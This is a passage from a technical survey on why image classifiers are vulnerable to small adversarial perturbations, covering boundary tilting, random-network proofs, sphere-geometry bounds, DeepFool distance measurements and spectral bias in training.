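Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the shift $\varepsilon m n$ matters only relative to the score. If an image gains pixels while the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, the score also grows in proportion to $n$, so the ratio of shift to score stays the same.

They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, with a little noise added to both versions. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between its boundary and the training examples, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Changing the classification of 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels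 gives 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so having 51 times as many inputs hardly helped the attacker.

Both sides have a point, and an angle shows where each one applies. For a linear score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ with no constant term, the first-order distance is exact and equals

$$\frac{|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}|}{\|\mathbf{w}\|} = \|\mathbf{x}\|\,|\cos\varphi|,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the weights and the picture. Enlarging a digit enlarges the weight pattern in the same way and leaves $\varphi$ alone. If the weights have no relation to the picture, however, $\cos\varphi$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The score then grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, the aligned shift still grows like $n$, and the boundary gets relatively closer as the picture gains pixels. What the linear argument really needs is a gradient nearly perpendicular to the picture.

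Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 pixel picture was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving a picture to the boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it equally far again produces a genuine member of the other class. An L-infinity change of 8/255 covers only about 6% of the distance to the boundary, even though all 5,000 pixels in the right half contribute.

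### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed an alternative based on the fact that images of a given kind occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes correctly within this part and still tilt so far that it lies close to the data on both sides.

Suppose the pictures have variance 1 in one direction and $10^{-6}$ in another. Tilting a linear boundary so that its normal turns from 9° to 81° away from the first direction, towards the second, changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of normally distributed pictures, so the accuracy stays almost the same. But for a picture with no component in the second direction, the distance to the boundary shrinks to $\cos 81^\circ/\cos 9^\circ \approx 0.16$ times its original value.

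Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as an angle from the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns a picture to the class with the closest average. To see what causes tilting, they went back to the black-and-white problem and replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise. An SVM tilted by 3% of a right angle when regularisation allowed it to misclassify some training pictures, and by 97% when it had to classify them all correctly. In the second case, barely perceptible, noise-like changes flipped the SVM's predictions.

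The score is linear, as it was for the checkerboard classifier, but here training produced the sensitivity to fine detail. The perturbations also look like the ones that fool deep networks.

On the 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from about 5% of a right angle with the strongest regularisation to 92% with nearly the weakest. Test error was lowest in between, at a setting where the boundary had already tilted somewhat. Some of the tilt therefore bought accuracy, and only the rest came from overfitting. Rescaling the data can make matters much worse. After a transformation that gives every direction of variation the same variance, an SVM had a test error of just 1.5%, but changes of the order of $10^{-18}$ flipped its predictions. (Tanay and Griffin trace that extreme value to numerical residue in directions that should have had no variance. Random noise fools this classifier too.)

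For deep networks, the tilting theory is still a hypothesis. Tanay and Griffin suggested that overfitting produces a non-linear version of tilting, because the perturbations look similar. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions in which the data vary little. If so, such training could improve robustness by turning the boundary, even if the boundary has no ripples to remove.

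### Networks with random weights

A proof that gradients are nearly perpendicular to their inputs does exist for one kind of deep network. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, studied networks with random Gaussian weights, no training and a single output $f$, whose sign is the prediction. Their first condition is that the output is small for its slope:

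$$|f(\mathbf{x})| \ll \|\nabla f(\mathbf{x})\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|.$$

After dividing by the slope, the condition is that the first-order distance is a small fraction of the input's length. A random linear function in many dimensions satisfies it with high probability, for the reason given above.

The second condition is that the gradient hardly changes over that distance. For any step $\mathbf{u}$, the error of the linear prediction is at most

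$$\|\mathbf{u}\| \max_{\|\mathbf{v}\| \le \|\mathbf{u}\|} \|\nabla f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v}) - \nabla f(\mathbf{x})\|.$$

Suppose the output is 1, the gradient has length 1, and the input has length $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. If the gradient changes by no more than 10% within a distance of 1.2, a step of length 1.2 directly against the gradient lowers the output by at least $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$, which flips its sign. The step is about 2% as long as the input.

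It is hard to prove that a ReLU network meets the second condition, because its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Bartlett and colleagues wrote the gradient as a product of the weight matrices and the units' on-off patterns, then split the difference between the gradients at two nearby inputs into one term per layer. Each term involves only the units in that layer that switch between the two inputs. A short step switches few of them, and their combined effect on the gradient is small when the layers are wide. The narrowest layer before a given point in the network determines how far the argument can go.

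The resulting theorem holds for a fixed depth and for layers that are not too narrow compared with the widest one. For any given non-zero input of dimension $d$, a step along the gradient flips the sign with high probability, and the step's length relative to the input's length is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{d}$. The creases still contain high frequencies, but the proof shows that they barely change the slope between the input and the boundary.

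The constant grows exponentially with depth, so the theorem is weak for deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, the random function becomes almost constant and the flips disappear. They left open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same argument to work. This matters because training raises the score gap on training pictures, and the proof does not rule out that it also turns the gradient towards those pictures.

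### Random noise and worst-case changes

The coin-toss calculation explains why networks that tolerate heavy noise can still fail under a tiny chosen change. If a flat boundary lies at distance $r$, the worst-case change needs only length $r$ to reach it. A change of L2 length $\rho$ in a random direction moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by only about $\rho/\sqrt{n}$, so random noise must be around $\sqrt{n}$ times longer than the worst-case change to flip many predictions.

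Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that the chance of random noise pushing an input across a nearby flat boundary shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. They extended the result to curved boundaries, provided each is a plane warped with a limited slope. In these models, even a linear classifier can be accurate and tolerate random noise while being vulnerable to small chosen changes.

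Sutton and colleagues also trained small networks to separate pairs of classes. On CIFAR-10, a gradient-based attack flipped the classification of about 90% of the test pictures. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these pictures, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the attack's. With perturbations up to twice as long, at least one of the 2,000 flipped the classification for 0.17% of the pictures. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, random perturbations up to ten times as long as the attack's succeeded on 2.5%.

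These figures agree with the theory in outline, but a flat boundary at exactly the attack's distance would give quite different numbers:

| Test pictures | Noise length relative to attack | Flipped, if the boundary were flat | Flipped, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | practically none | 2.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.003% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.002% | 13.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 99% | 57.43% |

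The CIFAR-10 discrepancy may not mean much, because a flat boundary could produce the 40% if the attack overshot the nearest boundary by about 60% on the affected pictures. Overshooting cannot explain the last row, because a closer flat boundary would have produced more than 99% flips. So on many Fashion-MNIST pictures (small grey images of clothing), the region of the wrong class must be smaller than the whole region behind a flat boundary.

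In the calculation below, the curvature of the decision boundary changes how easily random noise crosses it, but not how close it is to the input. This bears on the view that high curvature causes adversarial examples, which *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) traces to 2016 work by Fawzi and colleagues. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 away from a CIFAR-10 picture. If it is flat, random noise of length about 5.5 flips the prediction 16% of the time. If it bends towards the picture on all sides, like the inside of a sphere of radius 10, noise of length 1.4 flips the prediction about half the time. The worst-case distance is 0.1 in both cases. A boundary that bends away from the picture makes noise less likely to flip the prediction.

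The gap between random and worst-case changes also explains why training on noise does little to protect against worst-case changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random changes of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each pixel, and FGSM still fooled them 86.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. When the noise was drawn uniformly from between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the rate was 90.4%. Sutton and colleagues found that training on even large random perturbations did not significantly reduce vulnerability and lowered accuracy a lot.

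### Two concentric spheres

The arguments so far all concern the classifier, but Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for a cause in the geometry of the data. Their inputs were random points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, and the task was to identify which sphere each point came from.

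They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It then made no errors on 20 million new ones. A version of PGD that kept each point on its own sphere still found errors, at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Since the altered points stay on the sphere, they are genuine members of the class, so the usual worry about attacks leaving the data behind does not arise. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. (The 0.18 is a distance to the nearest mistake. The decision boundary has to pass between the spheres, so even a perfect classifier with its boundary halfway has it only 0.15 away.)

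Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on the inner sphere can't be far away unless they are extraordinarily rare. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of that sphere right, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. For a given total area of errors, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from everything else is a single cap around one pole. In many dimensions, though, nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, and a cap containing 1% of the area of a 500-dimensional sphere starts just 0.10 above it. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million pushes the nearest error out only from 0.10 to about 0.23.

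The bound holds for every classifier, whatever the frequencies in its score. On this data, smoothing a classifier could move its errors farther from typical points only up to that limit, and moving them beyond it would require making fewer errors. The harmful sensitivity therefore can't be removed here while leaving everything else about the classifier unchanged.

A simpler network from the same experiments shows what the errors can look like. Gilmer and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring, so that after a rotation of the input the decision boundary is the ellipsoid $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$. The classifier is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned coefficients that all met this condition. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its 500 coefficients were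 outside the range (325 according to the text, 394 according to a figure caption). The wrong coefficients average out on a typical point, but a point that lies mostly along one axis whose coefficient is far outside the range can be misclassified.

The score here is a quadratic, with no oscillation. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution, training kept lowering the average loss, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

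It is unclear how much of this carries over to photographs. The theorem depends on the geometry of a sphere, and nobody has a comparable description of the set of all cat pictures. It also applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and the unlimited-data result shows that a classifier can avoid those errors on this task.

### Feature compression

Gao and colleagues reject the gap between tolerance to random and worst-case changes as an explanation for why small changes flip neural classifiers, because good classifiers have this gap too. In their examples with inputs of dimension $d$, the best classifier tolerates worst-case changes of a size proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ and random changes $\sqrt{d}$ times larger. The neural network has the same gap, but the size of the worst-case change it tolerates does not grow with $d$. They attribute the network's worse performance to feature compression,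 meaning that its output depends on a small part of the difference between the classes.

Their basic theorem uses $d$ random Gaussian points $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_d$, each with its own label. Any two points are at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point tolerates changes of up to half that distance, or about 39 when $d = 3072$. The theorem compares this classifier with a linear network that gives each point a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class.

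The proof builds a set of perpendicular directions one point at a time (a QR decomposition). The first direction follows $\mathbf{x}_1$, and each later one follows the part of the next point that is perpendicular to all the earlier directions. The score for class $d$ has to be zero at the first $d-1$ points, which span the first $d-1$ directions, so it can depend only on the last direction. The point $\mathbf{x}_d$ has a length of about 55, but its component in the last direction is a single Gaussian number, typically around 1.

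An attacker can therefore ignore almost all of $\mathbf{x}_d$. Removing the last component and adjusting the one before it gives class $d$ a score of 0 and class $d-1$ a score of 1. This change has a typical length of 2 in any dimension, and the two scores are equal halfway along it, so the boundary is about 1 away instead of 39.

For general networks, Gao and colleagues compare two routes that lower the score gap by the same amount. One goes straight toward the nearest example of the other class, at an angle $\theta$ to the gradient, and the other is the attacker's route, which follows the gradient. If the gradient has about the same length along both routes, the attacker's route is $\cos\theta$ times as long as the first. In experiments with ReLU networks on 17-dimensional data, $\cos\theta$ averaged 0.153 for one class, and the attack needed 0.155 times the change required to flip the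 best classifier.

The match is impressive, but a nearly flat boundary halfway between two examples gives that ratio whatever the cause of the angle. The agreement therefore mainly confirms that these networks were close to linear. A strong ripple would break the assumption of equal gradient lengths. The theorem also depends on linearity, because requiring exact zeros at $d-1$ points restricts a linear score to one direction, while a non-linear score could depend on more. "Root cause" is therefore too strong a term for feature compression, which looks more like a useful account of how a gradient comes to point the wrong way, much as boundary tilting is.

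A small change can flip a prediction without high frequency in the function, since linear and quadratic scores are enough. High frequency can still contribute. In the 3,072-input example, a picture with a score gap of 1.5 keeps its label after the aligned shift of 0.96, which leaves a gap of 0.54. If that picture sits at the crest of a ripple of amplitude 0.3, a change that also moves it to a trough removes another 0.6, and the prediction flips.

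## Measured distances from images to the decision boundary

Most of the measurements below rely on one search method, DeepFool, and share its weaknesses.

### How DeepFool searches

DeepFool repeats the first-order step described earlier until the label changes. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes the first-order distance from the current point to each rival class.
2. It moves the picture by the smallest of these distances, straight down that rival's gap.
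3. It stops if the label has changed, and otherwise starts again from the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of all the moves. The search often ends exactly on the boundary, so lengthening the perturbation by 2% at the end pushes the image across. According to *DeepFool*, the search usually needs fewer than three rounds, but it is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool can greatly overestimate the distance, as the ripple from the earlier calculation shows. From the crest where the trend is 0.2, its first step has length 1.0 and passes over ten thin slabs of the other class to a point where the gap is exactly zero. DeepFool stops there and returns 1.02, nearly 30 times the actual distance of 0.035. Starting a quarter-cycle further on, it finds the right distance, about 0.0104, within three rounds.

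Like any attack, DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It overestimates the distance most at the crests of strong ripples, so a survey of DeepFool distances could understate the effect the ripple explanation predicts.

### Distances relative to the size of the picture

*DeepFool* compares three methods for finding adversarial perturbations on six networks. Each figure below is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image, averaged over the test images. FGSM uses the smallest step size that fools the network on 90% of the test images.

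| Network | Pictures | DeepFool | Search of Szegedy and colleagues | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

If a typical pixel value is 0.5, the GoogLeNet figure corresponds to a typical change of about 0.001 per pixel value, or a quarter of a grey step in an 8-bit file. All six networks date from 2015 or earlier, so the measurements give a sense of scale but little information about current classifiers.

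The measured distance depends heavily on the search method. FGSM gives a robustness estimate for GoogLeNet 25 times as large as DeepFool's, and GoogLeNet appears more robust than CaffeNet under FGSM but less robust under DeepFool. When the researchers trained Network in Network further on FGSM examples, FGSM overestimated the gain in robustness and did not show an initial loss that DeepFool detected.

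In the doctoral thesis *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) used the search method of Szegedy and colleagues and reported the typical change per pixel value. It averaged 0.089 for a small MNIST network and 0.0107 for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. The ImageNet change is smaller per value but covers about 250 times as many values, so its total L2 length is larger, about 4.7 against 2.5, if both figures use the same pixel scale.

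### How the distance changes during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, ran DeepFool after every epoch (a full pass through the training data). When DeepFool found no change that flipped the classification, they added Gaussian noise to the image and tried again. They show results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and report the same pattern on CIFAR-10 without showing it.

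Before training, the boundary lay very close to the images, as expected from Bartlett and colleagues' theorem about random networks. The average distance rose sharply in the first epoch and then declined. The decline was steepest in the early epochs but continued after accuracy had almost stopped changing. Training and test images were about equally close to the boundary.

Overfitting is a poor explanation for this, because the distance fell while the test error was still falling. Mickisch and colleagues also rejected the idea that the networks were too small to be both accurate and robust, since adversarial training kept the distances much higher in networks of the same design. That argument holds only if the adversarially trained network is about as accurate as the ordinary one. This was nearly true on MNIST, where both networks reached near-optimal error and the adversarially trained one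 had nearly twice the average L2 distance.

They suggest instead that the training loss pulls the boundary towards misclassified pictures. Just after the boundary passes one of them, that picture is correctly classified but still very close to the boundary. This would account for some of the decline, though Mickisch and colleagues note that distances also shrank among pictures that had been correctly classified all along. The loss falls as score gaps grow, so the gaps were presumably growing while the distances shrank. If the first-order formula is roughly right here, the slopes must have grown faster than the gaps.

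### Why confident predictions can lie close to the boundary

A network's confidence depends on the gap between its class scores, but an image's distance to the decision boundary also depends on how fast that gap falls as the image changes. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten widens that gap to 10 and raises the confidence to 99.995%. But the gap also falls ten times as fast, and the boundary does not move, because a gap of zero is still zero after the multiplication.

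Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's score and the other scores grows, even when the network already classifies the picture correctly. Training can therefore lower the loss by scaling up the network's scores, which makes the network more confident without making it more robust.

Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images were on average significantly closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones, even though the networks usually assigned high confidence to both.

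### Distances within bands of image frequency

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how far an image must move to reach the decision boundary when it can move only in certain directions. They chose the directions using the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, or image frequencies, ranging from uniform grey to the finest detail. They ran DeepFool with changes confined to a small block of neighbouring frequencies, then repeated this for a series of blocks from coarse to fine. The altered images could have pixel values outside the valid range because the aim was to locate the boundary, not to produce realistic attacks.

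For a linear score, the distance to the boundary within a band is the score gap divided by the length of the gradient's component in that band. The two-pixel classifier from the start had a gap of 1.5 and a gradient of $(3, 4)$, so the distance is $1.5/3 = 0.5$ if only the first pixel may change, $1.5/4 = 0.375$ if only the second may change, and $1.5/5 = 0.3$ if both may change. A large distance in a band therefore means, at least roughly, that the score hardly responds to changes in that band.

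For a LeNet trained on MNIST and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, flipping the prediction took much larger changes along high image frequencies than along low ones. For a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, the distances to the boundary were much more even across frequencies. Standard networks are therefore not always hardest to flip with fine detail.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then tested whether the pattern came from the networks or from the data. They swapped the low and high frequencies in every picture and trained new networks on the altered pictures. On MNIST and ImageNet the distances swapped too, although not exactly. The new networks were still accurate (68% on the swapped ImageNet, compared with 76% on the original). The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine which directions are sensitive.

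The next experiment removed the finer patterns from the CIFAR-10 training pictures, keeping only the coarsest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 patterns. A network trained on these pictures had large distances to the decision boundary in the high frequencies, and it classified 89.7% of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 93.0% for the standard network. The standard network classified only 27.5% of the filtered pictures correctly. A few epochs of further training on filtered pictures removed the standard network's high-frequency sensitivity.

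In a related experiment, a network was trained on a mixture of coarse-only and fine-only pictures, then on the coarse ones alone. Its accuracy on fine-only pictures fell from 57% to 10%, and the boundaries in the high frequencies disappeared, even though they had not reduced accuracy on the coarse pictures. The accuracy and the boundaries both returned when the fine-only pictures were added back to the training data.

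They conclude that networks create boundaries only along directions that carry useful information in the training data. Networks don't create boundaries along every such direction, however. With the coarsest patterns removed from MNIST, a ResNet-18 still reached 98.7% accuracy, so the fine patterns contain plenty of information that the standard network did not use.

A test on artificial data also casts some doubt on the "only". The points had 100 dimensions, and the classes differed along just one of them. A deep network's median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 within the other 99, which contained pure noise. For a logistic regression, which is linear, the medians were 2.5 and 38.3. In the noise directions, the middle 90% of the distances ran from 4.9 to 31.6 for the network and only from 36.7 to 39.9 for the logistic regression. These measurements, made by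 Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, appear to contradict their own argument that a linear classifier would show fluctuations similar to the network's.

For a linear score, the ratio between the distances to the decision boundary in two fixed sets of directions is the same at every point. The network's distances varied about 1.9-fold along the useful direction and 6.5-fold in the noise directions, so their ratio was not constant, and the direction of the network's gradient must have changed from point to point.

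### Adversarial training and small shifts in the training data

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had larger distances throughout the spectrum, with the biggest growth in the high image frequencies on all three datasets. On MNIST and ImageNet, distances were already largest in the high frequencies, so doubling every distance would also produce the biggest growth there. CIFAR-10 is better evidence of a disproportionate effect on high frequencies, because its distances were fairly even before adversarial training.

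The perturbations used in training cannot directly explain this growth. On CIFAR-10, they consisted almost entirely of low image frequencies. On ImageNet, before adversarial training, the distance to the boundary in the high frequencies was already much greater than the size of the training perturbations. Perturbing the training images in some directions therefore changed the boundary in other directions.

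Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial points. Along one direction, the two classes lay a small distance $\varepsilon$ on either side of zero. Along a second direction, they alternated at twelve positions spaced 10 units apart. When $\varepsilon$ was below 0.2, the network made almost no use of the first direction and learned a score that alternated along the second. It switched abruptly when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.5, separating the classes with a nearly straight boundary across the first direction. Both solutions classified every test point correctly, and other random seeds gave the same result.

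This experiment also concerns function frequency, because moving the training points by half a unit replaced an oscillating function with one that barely oscillates. Yet the oscillating function can be more robust. A boundary halfway between neighbouring positions leaves every point 5 units away, while the straight boundary leaves points at most 0.5 away when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so smoothing the first function into the second would bring the boundary at least ten times closer.

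Altering a few training pictures can also reshape the boundary near them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced 100 of its training pictures with versions altered by DeepFool, keeping the original labels. After further training, accuracy was still 90%. The boundary had moved much farther from those 100 pictures in the directions of the original perturbations, but it had changed far less around 1,000 unaltered pictures.

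### How much boundary there is

The distance from an image to the boundary describes only the nearest part of the boundary. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measured how much boundary a region contains. In a plane, the boundary is a curve and they measure its length. For images, they measure the equivalent of surface area in thousands of dimensions, which they call volume.

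Their method estimates how much of the region lies in a thin layer around the boundary. In a plane, the points within $\varepsilon$ of a smooth curve of length $\ell$ cover an area of about $2\varepsilon\ell$. Hermann Weyl's 1939 formula extends this to any number of dimensions. Its corrections for curvature begin at $\varepsilon^3$, so they hardly matter when the layer is thin. Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 random points in each region and counted how many FGSM could flip with a step of $\varepsilon$ between 0.0003 and 0.003. The share of points that flip is roughly proportional to the volume of the boundary. Since FGSM misses some flips, the count gives a lower bound on the size of the layer.

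(Weyl's formula uses L2 distance and FGSM uses L-infinity, so the researchers prove that the two differ by a nearly constant factor for random flat boundaries. They put the L2 distance at about 0.8 times the L-infinity distance, which is impossible, because the L2 size of a change is never smaller than its L-infinity size. The proof has lost a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and the right value for CIFAR-10 is about 44. The method needs only a constant factor, so it survives.)

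One study trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. In convolutional networks, the volume near training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, while the volume between classes generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. The results support only the claim that volume and accuracy have turning points at similar dropout rates, which is much weaker than the abstract's description of volume as "inversely proportional" to accuracy.

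None of these experiments measured robustness. The boundary's volume might still help to detect ripples, because a ripple adds boundary and a steeper slope does not. In the earlier example, the trend alone crosses zero once, so the boundary is one sheet, and it would still be one sheet if the trend were ten times steeper. With the ripple added, the gap crosses zero 25 times along the same line, so the boundary has 25 sheets. However, a large volume would not prove that a ripple exists, because a boundary that winds between the classes also has a large volume.

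### Flips with no change to the input

A prediction can flip even when the image stays the same, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) often split a long sum among parallel threads and combine the parts in whatever order they finish, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same input.

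Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, first tested the effect of addition order on a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs. For a point exactly on the boundary, where the score should be zero, different orders of addition gave scores between about $-3 \times 10^{-9}$ and $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The flips stopped when they moved the point about $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$ away from the boundary. In 1,000 ordinary runs on a GPU, the flips stopped at about $0.7 \times 10^{-9}$. One grey level in an 8-bit image is over a million times larger than either distance.

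They also tested networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, but did not test image classifiers. Ordinary variation between runs had no effect on average accuracy, which was 405 correct out of 500 with or without a fixed order of addition. They then tried to make rounding lower the accuracy by running large matrix multiplications on the same GPU to disturb the order of addition. This reduced the average from 405 to 403 for unaltered inputs, and from 316 to 303 for inputs that an attack had already pushed towards the boundary. The second drop is 2.6 percentage points, less than the 4.6% in the abstract.

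Rounding therefore matters mainly for inputs that are almost on the boundary, such as the points DeepFool reaches before it lengthens the perturbation by a final 2%. It cannot explain why ordinary pictures are close to the boundary.

### The same distance from three different causes

A short distance does not reveal whether slope, curvature or oscillation caused it. Consider three score gaps along a line leading away from a picture:

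| Formula for the gap | At the picture | After 0.05 | After 0.10 | After 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady slope, $0.5 - 10t$ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Curvature, $0.5 - 200t^2$ | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| Oscillation, $0.5\cos(10\pi t)$ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

All three formulas start with the same gap and reach the boundary after a movement of 0.05. Restricting the movement to a band of image frequencies does not distinguish them, because each formula could describe movement along a coarse or fine pattern.

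The slope at the picture would identify the first case, since it is 10 there and zero in the other two. The curvature at the picture would barely separate those two, at 400 and about 493. They differ clearly only farther along the line, where the oscillating gap returns to 0.5 and the original label comes back.

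## Measured frequencies of trained networks, and how training produces them

A function that slopes steadily and one that oscillates can have decision boundaries at the same distance from an image, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of their frequencies. Nobody can compute those frequencies in full for an image classifier. The standard calculation evaluates the function at every point of a grid covering the input space. For CIFAR-10, a grid with only two points along each input dimension has $2^{3072}$ points, about $10^{925}$. Rahaman and colleagues derived an exact formula for ReLU networks that avoids the grid, but it has one term for each linear region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

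Researchers therefore use indirect methods. Some add a wave of known frequency to the training labels and test whether the network learns it. Others track how the network's output changes along straight lines between images.

### Slow waves first

The full spectrum is easy to calculate for a network with a single input. Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 points of the ten-wave curve described earlier and computed the network's spectrum every 100 steps. The network learned the slow waves first, a tendency called spectral bias, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest.

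Networks may learn low frequencies before high ones for two reasons. First, the size of a network's weights limits its Lipschitz constant, and training increases the weights only gradually. In experiments, weight norms rose as the higher frequencies appeared, and capping the weights stopped a network from fitting the high frequencies of a sharp peak. Second, adjusting a weight changes high-frequency components less than low-frequency ones. For a ReLU network, the effect on a component of frequency $k$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$.

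When Rahaman and colleagues randomly perturbed a trained network's weights, its high-frequency components weakened first, which suggests that these components depend on the coordinated values of many weights.

*How You Start Matters for Generalization* (Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version, which covers all the usual architectures. It shows that the speed at which training changes a frequency component falls to zero as the frequency goes to infinity. But this result only describes the limit, so it does not establish that a network learns a 5-cycle component before a 50-cycle one.

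### Waves hidden in the labels

To study spectral bias on images, Rahaman and colleagues took two classes of MNIST digits, labelled them 0 and 1, and added a wave to the labels:

$$\tau_k(\mathbf{x}) = \tau_0(\mathbf{x}) + \beta \sin(k\|\mathbf{x}\|).$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the true label, $\beta$ is the strength of the noise, and $\|\mathbf{x}\|$ is the digit's L2 length. The network was trained on the altered labels and tested against the true ones. Slow noise worsened the network's best score, and stronger slow noise worsened it more. With fast noise, the test loss dipped early in training and then rose. At the dip, the network had learned to tell the digits apart but had not yet learned the noise. When the noise was fast enough, even strong noise hardly affected the score at the dip.

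A follow-up experiment replaced the single wave with the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel, a set of patterns that oscillate faster and faster over the MNIST data. The network matched the true labels at around the 200th training step, when the test loss was lowest, and learned the fast patterns afterwards.

The strength of the bias depends on the architecture. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the label test on networks that multiply their internal signals together and found much smaller dips, because these networks learn the high-frequency noise sooner. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) reported a similar result for the digits 3 and 8.

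The "fast" noise that the network did not readily learn is very slow by the standards of an adversarial perturbation. In the formula as Rahaman and colleagues print it, $k = 0.5$ gives one oscillation per 12.6 units of L2 distance, while a typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9. DeepFool flipped MNIST digits with changes of 11% to 20% of their length, or one to two units. If networks do not readily learn even this wave, there is little reason to expect them to learn a strong ripple that reverses within one unit, unless something in the training data requires it.

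### The noise-fitting score

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended the label test to ten classes and to modern networks. They moved some of the probability in each CIFAR-10 label from the true class to all ten classes equally, and used a wave to decide how much:

$$S(\mathbf{X}) = \alpha\big(1 + \sin(2\pi f(\|\mathbf{X}\| - \mu))\big), \qquad \bar{\mathbf{y}} = (1 - S)\,\mathbf{y} + \tfrac{1}{10}\,S.$$

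Here $\mu$ is the average length of a training picture, and $\mathbf{y}$ is the original label, with probability 1 on the true class. The value of $\alpha$ is at most 0.5, which keeps $S$ between 0 and 1. For a picture with $S = 0.5$, the new label gives probability 0.55 to the true class and 0.05 to each of the others.

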